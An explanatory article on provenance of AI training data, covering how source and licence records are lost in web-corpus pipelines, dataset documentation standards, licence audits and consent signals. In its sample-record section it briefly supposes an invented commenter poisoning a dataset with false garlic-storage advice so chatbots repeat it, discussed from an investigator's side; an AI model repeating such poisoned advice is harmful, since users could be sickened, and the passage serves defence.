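# Provenance Tracking for AI Training Data and Its Uses for Safety

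## What is training data provenance, and where is it lost?

Training data provenance is the record of where an AI model's training data came from, who made it, on what terms others may use it, and how it was processed before training. The full set of data, which may include text, images or code, is called the training corpus. For a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the corpus can contain trillions of tokens (words and fragments of words), much of it from public web pages. Most provenance tools grew out of work on copyright, licensing and media authenticity. AI safety researchers are also interested in these records because many of a model's faults originate in its data.

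*PROV-DM* (2013) is a general model of provenance published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with a history, such as a web page or a file. An activity is something that happens to entities over time, such as copying or editing. An agent is whoever or whatever bears responsibility, such as a person, a company or a piece of software. Activities use entities and generate new ones, and one entity can derive from another.

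A product does not necessarily derive from everything used in making it. In W3C's example, a painter mixes some paint that never reaches the canvas, so the painting does not derive from that paint. AI pipelines also process plenty of data that is never used to train the model. A log may show that a developer's software read a web page, even though a filter removed the page an hour later, before training.

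### Provenance, authenticity, truth and cause

Suppose a cook publishes a recipe for garlic preserved in oil. The page carries a Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY), which lets anyone reuse the text as long as they credit the author. Below the recipe, a stranger with the screen name marlow77 has commented that the jar keeps for months on the kitchen shelf. The comment is wrong, because garlic in oil at room temperature can grow the bacterium that causes botulism.

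The comment's provenance is its history: which account posted it, when, on which page, under what terms, and who copied it afterwards. Authenticity is the narrower question of whether marlow77 really posted these words. Content credentials, which are signed records of a file's making and editing, address that question for media files. Truth is a separate matter, since an authentic comment with a complete and accurate record can still be false and put someone in hospital. W3C claims only that provenance can help people make trust judgements.

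If a chatbot later tells a user to leave the jar on the shelf, we may want to know whether this comment caused it to do so. Estimating which training examples caused a behaviour is called training data attribution. *Large Language Model Sourcing* (Pang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) expresses it as a sensitivity, meaning how far the probability of an output shifts when some part of the training data changes. A provenance record can show that the comment is in the corpus, but other pages may give the same bad advice, and the record cannot show which of these sources influenced the chatbot's answer.

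In *OLMoTrace*, Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) describe a search tool they built for OLMo, a family of language models with public training data. In about four and a half seconds, it finds long word-for-word matches between a model's answer and everything the model trained on. They warn users not to treat a match as the cause of the answer, or as evidence that the answer is right.

The word "attribution" is confusing here because it has three meanings. In PROV, it means ascribing a thing to an agent, such as a blog post to its author. In a Creative Commons licence, it means giving credit. Machine-learning researchers usually use it to mean identifying a cause.

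### Pretraining and fine-tuning

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of general text. Fine-tuning then adjusts the model with much smaller datasets built for specific purposes, such as questions paired with good answers. For one OLMo model, Liu and colleagues count about 4.6 trillion tokens of pretraining data, 34 billion for a middle stage and 1.6 billion for everything after that.

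Fine-tuning datasets lose their history mostly through repackaging. *Data Authenticity, Consent, & Provenance for AI are all broken* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) describes "datasets-of-datasets", which combine hundreds of earlier datasets. Their compilers often neglect or lose the original records. Provenance can also be lost when a model writes the text. If a model turns the garlic recipe into question-and-answer pairs, the pairs have no obvious place for the cook's name. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes a Dutch-first pretraining corpus that includes synthetic text only if it transforms a traceable source, as a machine translation does. The corpus excludes text that a model wrote from a bare prompt, since its facts may have no traceable origin.

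Pretraining data loses its history in bulk processing, and the recipe page can show how.

### From recipe page to training block

**Crawling.** A program called a crawler visits the page and stores a copy. Common Crawl, a free public archive of such copies, supplied sixty percent of the training data for OpenAI's GPT-3, according to Longpre and colleagues. According to Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, the archive's two main formats are WARC files, which hold each page's full HTML code and details of the request, and WET files, which hold only text.

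The WARC file preserves nearly everything visible: the address, the time of the visit, the cook's byline, the licence notice, and marlow77's name beside the comment. Several well-known corpora, including C4 and Dolma, were built from WET files, which lack the HTML. Neither format can record what the page never showed, such as who marlow77 is or that the cook copied the recipe from a cookbook. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) calls the second problem "license laundering", in which someone redistributes a copyrighted work under a licence that they had no right to grant.

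**Text extraction.** Next, software strips out menus, adverts and code to leave plain text. The licence is the detail most likely to be lost. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) explains that Creative Commons pages typically carry a standard identifier in their HTML before extraction. Many sites display the licence only as an image badge. The byline can also be lost. The parser behind *AICC* (2025), a large web corpus, deletes header and sidebar elements before it identifies the main content, so it removes any author's name placed there.

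Whether the comment survives depends on the extraction software. Trafilatura, a popular extractor, is designed to keep lists, tables and comments. Another, jusText, favours full sentences, so it might well keep marlow77's advice and drop the list of ingredients. In *Beyond a Single Extractor*, Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) ran three common extractors over the same crawled pages and applied the same filtering procedure to each output. Only 39% of the pages that survived did so with more than one extractor. The choice of extractor may therefore determine whether the recipe is in the corpus at all.

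A developer can preserve the licence information by reading it before extraction. Kandpal and colleagues, who built an eight-terabyte corpus of openly licensed text, searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons markers and then checked the thousand largest sites by hand. They kept the 537 sites where they could confirm that the licence applied to all of the text. Van Oort and colleagues give the example of a footer whose CC BY notice covers only the site's icons. Their tool, C5, therefore stores where on the page it found each licence. *Common Corpus* (2025) repeats an older warning about blogs where every article has its own licence. Marlow77's comment is a similar case, since a cook cannot license a stranger's words by putting a notice on the page.

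The Common Pile includes Foodista, a real community recipe site much like the invented one, with all its content under CC BY. Kandpal and colleagues put each page's title and author at the top of the extracted text and added the readers' comments at the end. The author's name is still there, but as ordinary text in the document, and it now appears above sentences that other people wrote.

**Filtering.** Filters remove pages that are in the wrong language, repetitive or of low quality. They also add metadata. The *FineWeb Datasheet*, which documents a web corpus from Hugging Face, includes a sample record with fields for the text, an identifier, the web address, the crawl and its date, the path of the source file, the language, a confidence score for the language, and the length in tokens. The record has no field for an author or a licence.

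Some cleaning rules remove provenance information directly. Kandpal and colleagues deleted licence statements from some sources as boilerplate and replaced email addresses with a placeholder. Deleting a licence statement does no harm if the developer has already saved the licence in its own field. If the only copy was a sentence at the foot of the recipe, the licence is lost at this step. Marlow77's advice probably stays in the text, because a quality score applies to the text as a whole and one false sentence on a well-written page will hardly change it.

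**Deduplication.** Developers then remove near-copies, because repeated text harms training and encourages memorization. For FineWeb, Hugging Face used a method called MinHash. It breaks each page into overlapping five-word sequences and computes 112 short numerical fingerprints from them, in 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints agree in at least one group. If the pages have similarity *s*, each fingerprint agrees with probability *s*, and the chance of a match is

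1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴

Suppose a copycat site has taken the recipe without the comments, which make up a fifth of the sequences on the original page. The two pages then have a similarity of 0.8 and a 92% chance of matching. If they match, deduplication removes one of them, and Li and colleagues note that the choice between two duplicates can be arbitrary. If it keeps the copycat's page, the cook's address and the comments are lost, and if it keeps the cook's page, the corpus has no record of the other copy. One dataset on Hugging Face does keep more information, with fields for the number of duplicates and the size of each group of near-copies, but it still has only one address per document.

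**Mixing.** Developers train models on some sources more than others. Kandpal and colleagues weighted theirs by quality, aiming for at most six repetitions in a one-trillion-token run. When they doubled the length of the run, the model was trained on some sources up to 16 times. A list of what is in the corpus therefore doesn't show how often the model was trained on each source. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), an account of building a Tamil-first language model, separately reports 39.39 billion unique tokens in the final pack and 50 billion training tokens, including repeats. The model's developers also used provenance to set the weights. Machine-translated instruction data had made an earlier model worse, so they capped translated Tamil at about 1.5 billion of the 8.8 billion tokens available.

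Many projects do not keep such records. *IndustryLLM* (2026), which describes a model for industrial procurement, includes a table of unavailable information. For roughly 25 billion tokens of open web text, the missing details include the original volume, the cutoff date, how the text was deduplicated and how it was sampled in each phase of training. Without these details, nobody could work out how often the model was trained on the garlic recipe.

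**Tokenization and packing.** Finally, software converts the text into numbers, one per token, and joins the documents end to end. *Hubble* (2025), a suite of models for studying memorization, joins them in random order with a special marker between documents. The software then cuts the stream into blocks of fixed length, regardless of where documents begin and end. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses blocks of 2,048 tokens. The crème brûlée text is 69 tokens long, so nearly thirty like it would fit into one block. A longer page can be split, with the recipe in one block and marlow77's comment in the next.

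*OriginBlame* (Xue, 2026) reports that two standard tools, Datatrove and Megatron-LM, discard the metadata at this point and keep only the boundaries between documents. The address, which every earlier step had kept, is therefore missing from the file the model trains on.

Web addresses are lost because of engineering habit. OLMo's developers kept them, so OLMoTrace users can find the link to the original web page for most pretraining documents.

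### How fine the record must be

The granularity of a provenance record is the smallest unit it can identify. With a corpus-level record, a developer can say that the model trained on public web pages. A dataset-level record narrows that to FineWeb or the Common Pile, and a document-level record gives the recipe's web address. Separating the cook's words from marlow77's requires a passage-level record, and finding either of them in the packed file requires a token-level record.

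Most existing tools track provenance at a fairly coarse level. In Xue's comparison, common data-versioning systems work on files, tables or datasets, and experiment trackers record training runs. A dataset-level record can confirm that the dataset contains an author's work, but not where the work is, so if the author asks for its removal, the developer can only delete the whole dataset or do nothing.

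### Creators' needs and safety needs

Artists and writers want "compensation, control, and credit", as Longpre and colleagues put it. Control mainly means consent, or having a say in whether anyone may train a model on their work. By choosing CC BY, the cook has already permitted most reuse but can still claim credit. Many others have given no permission at all. Kandpal and colleagues cite estimates that paying the people who wrote pretraining text, even at low wages, would cost billions of dollars.

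Safety work starts when someone discovers a harm, such as dangerous advice in a model's answers or illegal images in a dataset. They then have to find the data responsible, explain how it got in and remove it. LAION-5B was among the most widely used collections of captioned images until it was removed from Hugging Face after reports that it contained thousands of images of child sexual abuse. Catching such material early matters because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, methods for making a trained model unlearn something often fail to remove it fully or damage the model in other ways.

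These needs only partly overlap. The cook needs a name and a licence to stay attached to the text. A safety team tracing marlow77's advice needs to find every copy of it, including those that deduplication removed. The licence is of little use to the team, because a corpus of only openly licensed pages could easily have included the comment.

### A patchwork of tools

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues concluded that "no complete system for data provenance exists". They found that separate groups had built separate tools for authenticity, consent and documentation, and that these tools did not work together. The table summarizes their comparison and gives each tool's main shortfall, taken from their discussion. Later sections update these findings.

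| Tool | Serves | Media | Coverage in 2024 | Extensible to new metadata | Main shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content authenticity techniques (content credentials, watermarks) | Authenticity | Limited | Growing | No | Suited to single files, not compilations |
| Robots.txt, a site's instructions to crawlers | Consent | Web pages | Growing | No | Yes-or-no signal without enforcement |
| Consent registries | Consent | All | Growing | No | Laborious to compile |
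| Documentation standards for datasets | Data properties | All | Growing, uneven | Yes | Weak incentives to adopt; accuracy suffers |
| Common Crawl | Data properties | Web pages | Wide | No | Little metadata |
| Hugging Face Datasets | Data properties | Limited | Growing, uneven | Yes | Documentation often incorrect |
| Data Provenance Initiative, an expert audit of popular text datasets | Data properties | Limited | Limited | Yes | Depends on expert labour |

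Most of these gaps apply to the garlic recipe. No content credential, robots.txt file or documentation sheet would lead anyone to marlow77's comment. A content credential could cover the photograph of the jar. The robots.txt file would record the wishes of whoever runs the site, which may differ from the cook's. A documentation sheet would describe the corpus in general terms.

The ratings are judgements made in a position paper whose first author also led the work behind the Data Provenance Initiative, which scores well on everything except scope. The trade-off in the ratings is still plausible, because accurate, detailed records took expert labour, while the broadest collections had thin or unreliable records. Longpre and colleagues want a common standard that would let anyone trace a dataset back through the datasets it was built from. They also warn that a standard that misses important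 biases and limitations could create a false sense of security and encourage people to use data unfit for the purpose, which is a particular concern for safety.

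## What do dataset documentation standards record?

The first dataset documentation standards were questionnaires that producers answered in ordinary prose. Newer standards turn the questions into labelled fields that software can read. Both kinds mostly describe a dataset as a whole rather than individual items such as the recipe page or marlow77's comment.

### Free-text forms

Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed data statements for language datasets in 2018. A data statement records why the compilers chose the texts, which varieties of a language the texts contain, who the speakers were, and who labeled the data. Its main purpose is to help readers foresee bias, since a system trained on one group's speech may work badly for another's.

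Timnit Gebru and colleagues modelled datasheets for datasets on the sheets that accompany electronic components. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists what a datasheet covers: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, intended and out-of-scope uses, distribution, and maintenance. Dataset nutrition labels are modelled on food labels and mainly present information that can be read quickly, such as summary statistics. Mahima Pushkarna and colleagues introduced data cards in 2022 as summaries for the teams that work with a dataset.

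Many producers record far less than these forms cover. Hugging Face's dataset card template has five sections: description, structure, creation, considerations for use, and additional information such as the licence. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined all 24,065 dataset repositories on the platform in March 2023. Only 30.9% had a non-empty card, although those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads. Among the non-empty cards, 86% of those for the 100 most downloaded datasets had all five sections filled in, compared with 7.9% of those for datasets with no downloads. Even the cards for popular datasets devoted only 2.1% of their length to considerations for use, the section meant for biases and limitations.

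These figures measure whether a section has text under its heading, and the text could still be wrong. They are also more reassuring for ordinary users than for safety teams, because an obscure fine-tuning dataset can do a lot of harm to the one model trained on it.

*Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (Rondina, Vetrò and De Martin, 2025) checked the download pages of 100 popular datasets from four repositories against a yes-or-no checklist based largely on datasheets. Ninety-five pages described tasks for which people had already used the data, but only 53 described how the producers had collected it and 39 how they had processed it. Two pages warned against particular uses. None listed errors or explained what happens to older versions. Some of the missing details may be in papers, which the study did not check.

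Every dataset from OpenML and the UC Irvine repository had licence information, compared with 48% of those from Hugging Face, because OpenML and UC Irvine have a metadata field for it. Producers would probably record more safety information if platforms added fields for it.

In some surveys, the source of the data is the item documented least often. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found it in only 18% of 321 sampled Hugging Face cards.

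### Croissant

Croissant is a metadata format from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities. *Croissant* (2024) describes how it extends Schema.org, a widely used vocabulary for describing datasets on the web. A Croissant file has four layers:

- general facts about the dataset, such as its name, description and licence
- a list of files, with their locations and formats, and often a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes)
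- the structure inside the files, such as the columns of a table and the type of data in each
- roles in machine learning, such as which column holds the labels and which rows are for testing.

A responsible-AI extension adds fields that resemble the questions in a datasheet. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) counts ten core descriptive fields and twenty responsible-AI fields in the current version. Eight of the responsible-AI fields cover collection and processing, including the raw sources, the collection period, cleaning steps and the handling of missing data. Six cover annotation, such as who the annotators were and which software they used. The rest cover maintenance, sensitive information, social impact, biases, limitations and intended uses.

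Version 1.1 of the *Croissant Format Specification* (MLCommons, 2026), published in January, also includes relationships from PROV, the W3C provenance model. A producer can use them to identify the source dataset for a dataset or part of it, the activity that generated it, and who is responsible. These relationships are the format's main way to record lineage, the chain of datasets and processing steps behind a dataset. According to MLCommons (2026), the new version also has structured usage policies so that software can enforce consent and licence terms.

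If a dataset has a column that gives each document's web address, as FineWeb does, a Croissant file can also describe that column. An investigator would then know which column to search for the recipe page's address, though the address itself is in the dataset and not in the Croissant file.

### The Data & Trust Alliance and OASIS

The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, wrote a provenance standard for business data and brought it to OASIS, a standards body. In the Open Source Initiative's *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI*, Lisa Bobbitt, who co-chairs the OASIS committee, lists eight kinds of metadata: source, lineage, legal rights, privacy and protection, recency, data type, intended use, and restrictions. The baseline fields include a unique identifier, the issuer, the dates of creation and issue, the places where the data is stored and processed, and the licence.

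The committee's charter, in OASIS's *Call for Participation*, provides for tags on databases, tables and columns. These tags suit a company's customer records better than a web crawl. For example, in a recipe dataset with a column for comments, one tag would cover all the comments, regardless of who wrote them.

The charter also excludes tags for misinformation and leaves that judgement to whoever uses the data, so even a complete record for the garlic advice could lack a warning.

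The committee had hoped to finish by late 2025. Six of its eight voting members approved a first draft in a ballot that Bobbitt opened, *OASIS DPS TC approval needed for Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0* (2026). OASIS's *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026) dates the draft to 7 May and sets 12 June as the end of the public review. No final standard appears to have followed by early December.

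### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a program. When someone discovers a flaw in one component, companies can search their lists for products that contain it. Safety teams need a similarly quick way to find every model trained on a poisoned dataset.

SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats for these lists, both now cover datasets. *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025) describes the dataset profile in SPDX 3.0, released in April 2024. The profile has fields for a dataset's origins, suppliers, collection processes, size, structure, preprocessing and intended uses, and for risks such as biases and sensitive data. A companion profile for AI models includes the sources of their training data.

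*TAIBOM* (2025), which proposes a rival format, describes SPDX as treating datasets like any other external file, with no special fields for their structure or provenance. That criticism is hard to reconcile with the fields in the 3.0 profile. The paper's account of CycloneDX is more useful. A CycloneDX list can include a dataset as a component, with hashes and external references, but *TAIBOM* finds no way to relate datasets to each other or to mark which were used for training and which for testing. An investigator could see that a model's list includes a recipe dataset without knowing whether the model was trained on it.

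A bill of materials can bind a model to a private dataset without exposing the data, as *Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (2026) points out. If the bill includes the dataset's hash, an inspector who later gains access to the dataset can check whether it matches the one listed.

### Apache Sourcelume

Apache Sourcelume is an open-source project with separate records for datasets and models. *The Apache® Software Foundation Announces New Top-Level Projects* (2026) presents it as a layer for signing and publishing metadata on top of existing standards. According to *Tiny model, full provenance* (Nierbeck and Goodyear, 2026), the dataset record covers origin, licence and chain of custody (who has held the data), and the model record lists the identifier of each dataset used in training, the number of tokens from it and its share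 of the total.

The model's producer must also choose a disclosure value of complete, partial or undisclosed. With an ordinary document, readers often cannot tell whether a short list of datasets is the full list. If the producer is honest, a "partial" label shows that datasets are missing, but not how much is missing. Nierbeck and Goodyear argue that an honest "undisclosed" is also worth publishing. It would at least let a customer filter out such models.

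### A sample record

Suppose a university group builds a dataset called Kitchen Pages, which includes the garlic recipe and its comments. The table gives a short record for it in the style of Croissant 1.1, with plain names for the fields. Arda and colleagues checked how often 102 dataset papers stated the information in each field, and the third column gives their results. A paper may omit a licence that appears on the dataset's web page, so these figures are not completion rates for Croissant files.

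| Field | Sample entry | Papers stating it | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Kitchen Pages 1.0 | 100% | Identification |
| Creator | A university food-data group | 100% | Credit; a contact for investigators |
| Licence | CC BY 4.0 | 24% | Licensing |
| Citation | The group's 2026 paper | 99% | Credit |
| Derived from | One Common Crawl snapshot | Not measured | Poisoning, dangerous capabilities, bias |
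| File hash | 7d1e…, one for each file | Not measured | Poisoning |
| Collection period | January 2026 | 26% | Poisoning |
| Raw data | Recipe pages in English, with comments | 100% | Poisoning, dangerous capabilities, bias |
| Preprocessing | Text extraction with Trafilatura; removal of near-copies | 94% | Poisoning, bias |
| Sensitive information | Commenters' screen names | 30% | Privacy |
| Known biases | Mostly American and British cooking | 74% | Bias |
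| Limitations | Nobody checked the comments for accuracy | 95% | Poisoning, bias |
| Intended use | Training chatbots to answer cooking questions | 100% | Judging whether a use is suitable |

**Poisoning.** Suppose marlow77 posted the garlic advice to make chatbots repeat it. An investigator could first check the collection period, because a January crawl cannot contain a comment posted in February. If the dates fit, the investigator can use the "derived from" field to find other datasets built from the same snapshot, which may also contain the comment. The preprocessing field lists Trafilatura, which is designed to keep comments, so the comment has a good chance of being in the final text.

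If someone tampers with a file after release, its hash will no longer match the record. But marlow77's comment was on the page before the group computed any hashes, so the poisoned file would pass the check.

Hashes also vary in quality. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani et al., 2026) compares records made by its own tool for seven open datasets with those that Hugging Face and Kaggle generate automatically. The tool recorded a hash and size for each file, while the platforms' records had placeholder links or a single checksum for a whole archive. An investigator with only an archive's checksum could tell that something in the archive had changed, but not which file.

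**Dangerous capabilities.** Suppose a model can explain how to grow the botulism bacterium, and its developer wants to know where it learned this. The raw-data and "derived from" fields can help the developer decide which datasets to search first, but they cannot show how much microbiology each dataset contains. For a general web corpus, a description such as "English web pages" would cover nearly any page an investigator might be looking for.

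**Bias.** The record is most useful for identifying bias, because concern about bias shaped many of the fields. A developer can see that Kitchen Pages contains little about West African cooking. For labelled datasets, the fields on annotators can help explain skewed labels, although only 43% of the 102 papers gave the annotators' demographics. The "known biases" field can only contain what the producer noticed and chose to write down.

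Even good documentation can hide a weak part of a dataset. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) examines XTREMESPEECH, a collection from four countries with one exemplary data statement covering all of it. Annotators' agreement on the Kenyan part was 0.13, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so anyone who judged the Kenyan labels by the data statement would have trusted them far too much.

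**Licensing.** The licence and citation fields serve only licensing and credit, as do Croissant's usage policies for licence terms. The creator field also gives investigators someone to contact. The publisher field in the full format is less dependable. When Arda and colleagues asked people to check its entries, the checkers agreed slightly less than chance would predict, because some took "publisher" to mean the site that hosts the dataset and others took it to mean the conference or the authors' institution.

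### What a safety investigator would not find

The most obvious gap is information about individual contributors. The Kitchen Pages record has no entry for marlow77 and would not show that the same account had posted on forty other recipe sites. Even adding a web address for each document would not separate the comment from the recipe.

Records also describe procedures without giving their results. An investigator who reads "removal of near-copies" cannot tell which pages the group removed. If the filters had deleted hundreds of nearly identical comments about garlic, the deletions would be strong evidence of a campaign, and a list of the deleted pages would lead the investigator to the accounts behind it.

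None of Croissant's thirty fields is specifically for safety screening. A producer who has scanned a dataset for known illegal images, hidden triggers or instructions for making weapons can mention it only in a general field, such as preprocessing or limitations. SPDX has risk fields, but they cover biases, sensitive data and anonymization methods. Without standard fields for a scan's name, date and findings, nobody can search thousands of datasets for those that were never scanned.

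A dataset's record normally covers its sources but not the models trained on it. To warn the developers who used Kitchen Pages, the university group would need links from the dataset to those models, and a way to publish a correction. Sourcelume's model records could supply the links if enough developers published such records. The records would also show how many tokens came from Kitchen Pages, but not how many times a model was trained on marlow77's comment or at what stage of training.

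### Adoption

Croissant is the most widely adopted dataset documentation standard. Al Attrach and colleagues report that it covers hundreds of thousands of datasets across Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Google's dataset search. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, requires Croissant's responsible-AI metadata with every dataset submitted in 2026. The Open Data Institute lists Common Crawl, the source of many training corpora, among the new adopters of version 1.1.

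Most of that coverage is thin, however. Platforms generate Croissant files automatically, and according to Arda and colleagues, these files contain only structural information, such as file formats and columns. People have to fill in the fields on collection, bias and limitations. Writing a record by hand takes 15 to 30 minutes, according to Al Attrach and colleagues, and Hugging Face gained more than 32,000 datasets a month in 2025. At that rate, documenting just the new datasets would take at least 8,000 hours a month.

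People can save work by having a language model write the record. Arda and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill in all thirty fields from dataset papers, and human reviewers marked the entries fully correct in 83.4% of their ratings. The systems they tested did worst on the long responsible-AI fields, which a safety investigator would want most and for which the information is often scattered through a paper.

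Records that connect models to datasets are much rarer. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found that only 7.1% of 1.9 million models on Hugging Face declared any training dataset in their metadata. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) lists missing dataset declarations among the main gaps in bills of materials generated for models on the platform. Coverage is patchy even for licensing, the purpose these tools serve best. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) cites a finding by Stalnaker and colleagues that 27.6% of Hugging Face datasets declare a machine-readable licence.

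The OASIS charter cites tests of the Data & Trust Alliance's standard at IBM, where the time needed to clear data for use fell by 58% for data from other companies and by 62% for IBM's own. Faster clearance is a good commercial reason to adopt the standard, but it is not evidence that the records help anyone catch bad data.

### Unverified statements

Readers have to trust the producer for nearly everything in these records that matters for safety. Software can check some of the rest by recomputing a hash, confirming that a file exists, or comparing a column with its description. On 25 datasets from NeurIPS 2025, the column types that Al Attrach and colleagues' tool inferred from the files matched the submitted records 97.9% of the time. But these checks cannot establish from the files alone when the producer collected the data or whether it disclosed every source.

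The accuracy figures for language models have the same limitation. Arda and colleagues' reviewers compared each entry with the dataset's paper, so they counted an entry as correct if it matched what the producers wrote. If the producers were mistaken about their own data, an entry marked correct could repeat the mistake.

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) argues that outsiders can hardly verify descriptions of a dataset without access to all of the training data. A signature helps only a little, because it shows only who made a statement and that nobody has altered it since. An attacker could publish a poisoned dataset with a complete, valid and properly signed record.

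Nierbeck and Goodyear accept that Sourcelume cannot establish whether a licensing claim is true, but they argue that other people can check a claim more easily when it is in a standard form at a stable address than when it is in a paragraph of a PDF. This argument seems right, though limited. If two groups publish conflicting records for the same Common Crawl snapshot, software can detect the conflict, and if a signed claim is false, investigators can hold the signer responsible.

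Producers can also make honest mistakes. The university group could in good faith list all of Kitchen Pages, including the comments, as CC BY, and it would have no reason to suspect that marlow77's comment was an attack.

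## What have audits of dataset licences and consent found?

The licence is the part of a dataset's record that people have most reason to get right, because a mistake can lead to a lawsuit. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) tested how often recorded licences are correct. Lawyers and machine-learning researchers in the initiative audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 popular fine-tuning collections. A later audit by the same initiative covers speech and video.

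### Tracing licences by hand

For each dataset, the auditors gathered every licence they could find on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code (an index of research papers), and in the dataset's own paper. They then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself, since the licence in a GitHub repository may cover only the code. If a dataset had several licences, they applied the strictest conditions. Volunteers read roughly 500 papers to find out where the text originally came from.

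The three platforms listed no licence for 69% to 72% of the datasets. The auditors reduced that share to 31%. The table compares their findings with the labels on Hugging Face.

| Auditors' finding | Labelled for commercial use | Labelled non-commercial or academic only | No licence given | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial use allowed | 176 | 3 | 677 | 856 |
| Non-commercial or academic only | 122 | 93 | 217 | 432 |
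| No licence found for the data | 164 | 11 | 395 | 570 |

The auditors disagreed with 300 (53%) of the 569 licence labels that Hugging Face had for the datasets. Of those 300 labels, 286 were too permissive and 14 were too strict. In 122 of the 286 cases, the dataset's creators had ruled out commercial use, and in the other 164 the auditors could find no licence for the data.

Longpre and colleagues give a lower figure, 27%, for labels on Hugging Face that are too permissive. This is a share of all 1,858 datasets, and it counts blank labels as too permissive where the real terms are restrictive. Calculated the same way, the figure is 29% for GitHub and 16% for Papers with Code.

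The usual cause seems to be that contributors mistake the code's licence for the data's. The mistake is honest, but it nearly always favours people who want to use the data.

Some of the disagreement depends on the auditors' judgement that OpenAI's terms of use count as a non-commercial licence. These terms forbid customers to use the outputs of OpenAI's models to build competing models. They made up 12% of all the licences recorded, and lawyers dispute whether they bind someone who downloads a dataset that another person generated. The auditors also accepted the licences that creators stated, so if a creator had no right to license the text, the audit would still have recorded the licence as correct.

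### How a restriction disappears

Suppose Kitchen Pages, the invented recipe dataset, includes a nutritionist's blog that allows only non-commercial use. A student turns the blog into question-and-answer pairs and correctly releases them as non-commercial. Another group merges the pairs with forty other datasets and puts its merging scripts on GitHub under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. A volunteer then copies the merged data to Hugging Face, sees "MIT" in the GitHub repository, and lists it as the dataset's licence. A company that filters for MIT datasets then trains a commercial chatbot on the nutritionist's blog. Nobody has lied, but the company would have to trace the data back three steps to find the problem.

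Longpre and colleagues cite WizardCoder, a programming model whose developers licensed it for commercial use although they had trained it on OpenAI outputs. The FineWeb and Dolma datasets carry the ODC-By licence. Kandpal and colleagues explain that this licence covers only the collection, so each page's author still holds the copyright in that page.

Later audits traced licences further, from datasets to the models trained on them and the software that uses those models. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) found that non-commercial terms carried over from dataset to model only 20.7% of the time, and share-alike terms, which require derivatives to carry the same licence, only 3.9%. Permissive licences carried over 82.8% of the time. *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) finds the same pattern from dataset to finished application, with 95.1% of permissive licences carrying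 over, compared with less than 7% in every category that imposes obligations.

Changing a licence label is not always a breach, because courts have not settled whether a model is a derivative of its training data. Losing the original licence still matters for safety, because some AI licences prohibit harmful uses such as surveillance. According to *Don't Trust the Label*, those licences are kept in only 4.2% of the steps from model to application, so most application developers would not learn of the prohibition from the label.

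Even a correctly labelled dataset may lack the licence text and copyright notice, which permissive licences usually require people to pass on. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found that 96.5% of permissively labelled datasets lacked the licence text. Among models trained on datasets that had both, only 27.6% kept the copyright notice.

### Signals of consent

Most web pages have no licence for reuse, so their owners need another way to say whether AI developers may train on them. Owners usually use robots.txt, a text file at the root of a website that specifies which pages crawlers may visit. To refuse OpenAI's training crawler, for example, a site owner names GPTBot in the file and disallows every page, though compliance is voluntary.

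The robots.txt format dates from 1994 and was designed to manage crawlers, not the later use of the pages they collect. A site owner who objects to AI training therefore has to know the name of every AI company's crawler. Blocking CCBot, which collects pages for Common Crawl, also withholds the site's pages from researchers who use that archive. *terms.txt* (2026), which proposes a replacement, reports that more than a third of classified crawler requests come from bots with several purposes, so blocking a bot to prevent training can also remove a site from search results.

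Newer signals specify how content may be used, instead of which crawlers may access it. Content Signals, which the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare introduced in 2025, adds a line to robots.txt that can allow search but refuse AI training. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, has a working group on a common vocabulary for such preferences. The group's target date slipped from August 2025 to August 2026, according to its history in the IETF's *AI Preferences (aipref)*, and a summary on the group's site describes the work as "back to square one" after a failed final call for comments. Keller and Thomson (2026) warn that their April draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, does not reflect consensus in the group. It was due to expire on 30 October, and the companion draft, on how to attach preferences to web content, had already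 expired.

Really Simple Licensing (RSL) lets publishers set machine-readable terms, such as credit or a payment for each crawl, rather than just a yes or no (Creative Commons, *Integrating Choices in Open Standards*, 2025). The RSL Collective (2025) released version 1.0 on 10 December 2025 with more than 1,500 endorsers, including the Associated Press and The Guardian, but a publisher's endorsement does not oblige any AI developer to pay.

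All of these signals depend on the website. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) has a training and data mining assertion that goes inside a media file's C2PA content credential. A creator can mark data mining, generative training, other AI training and AI inference (running a model on the file) separately as allowed, not allowed or constrained. The assertion can follow a photograph to other sites, unless someone strips the metadata.

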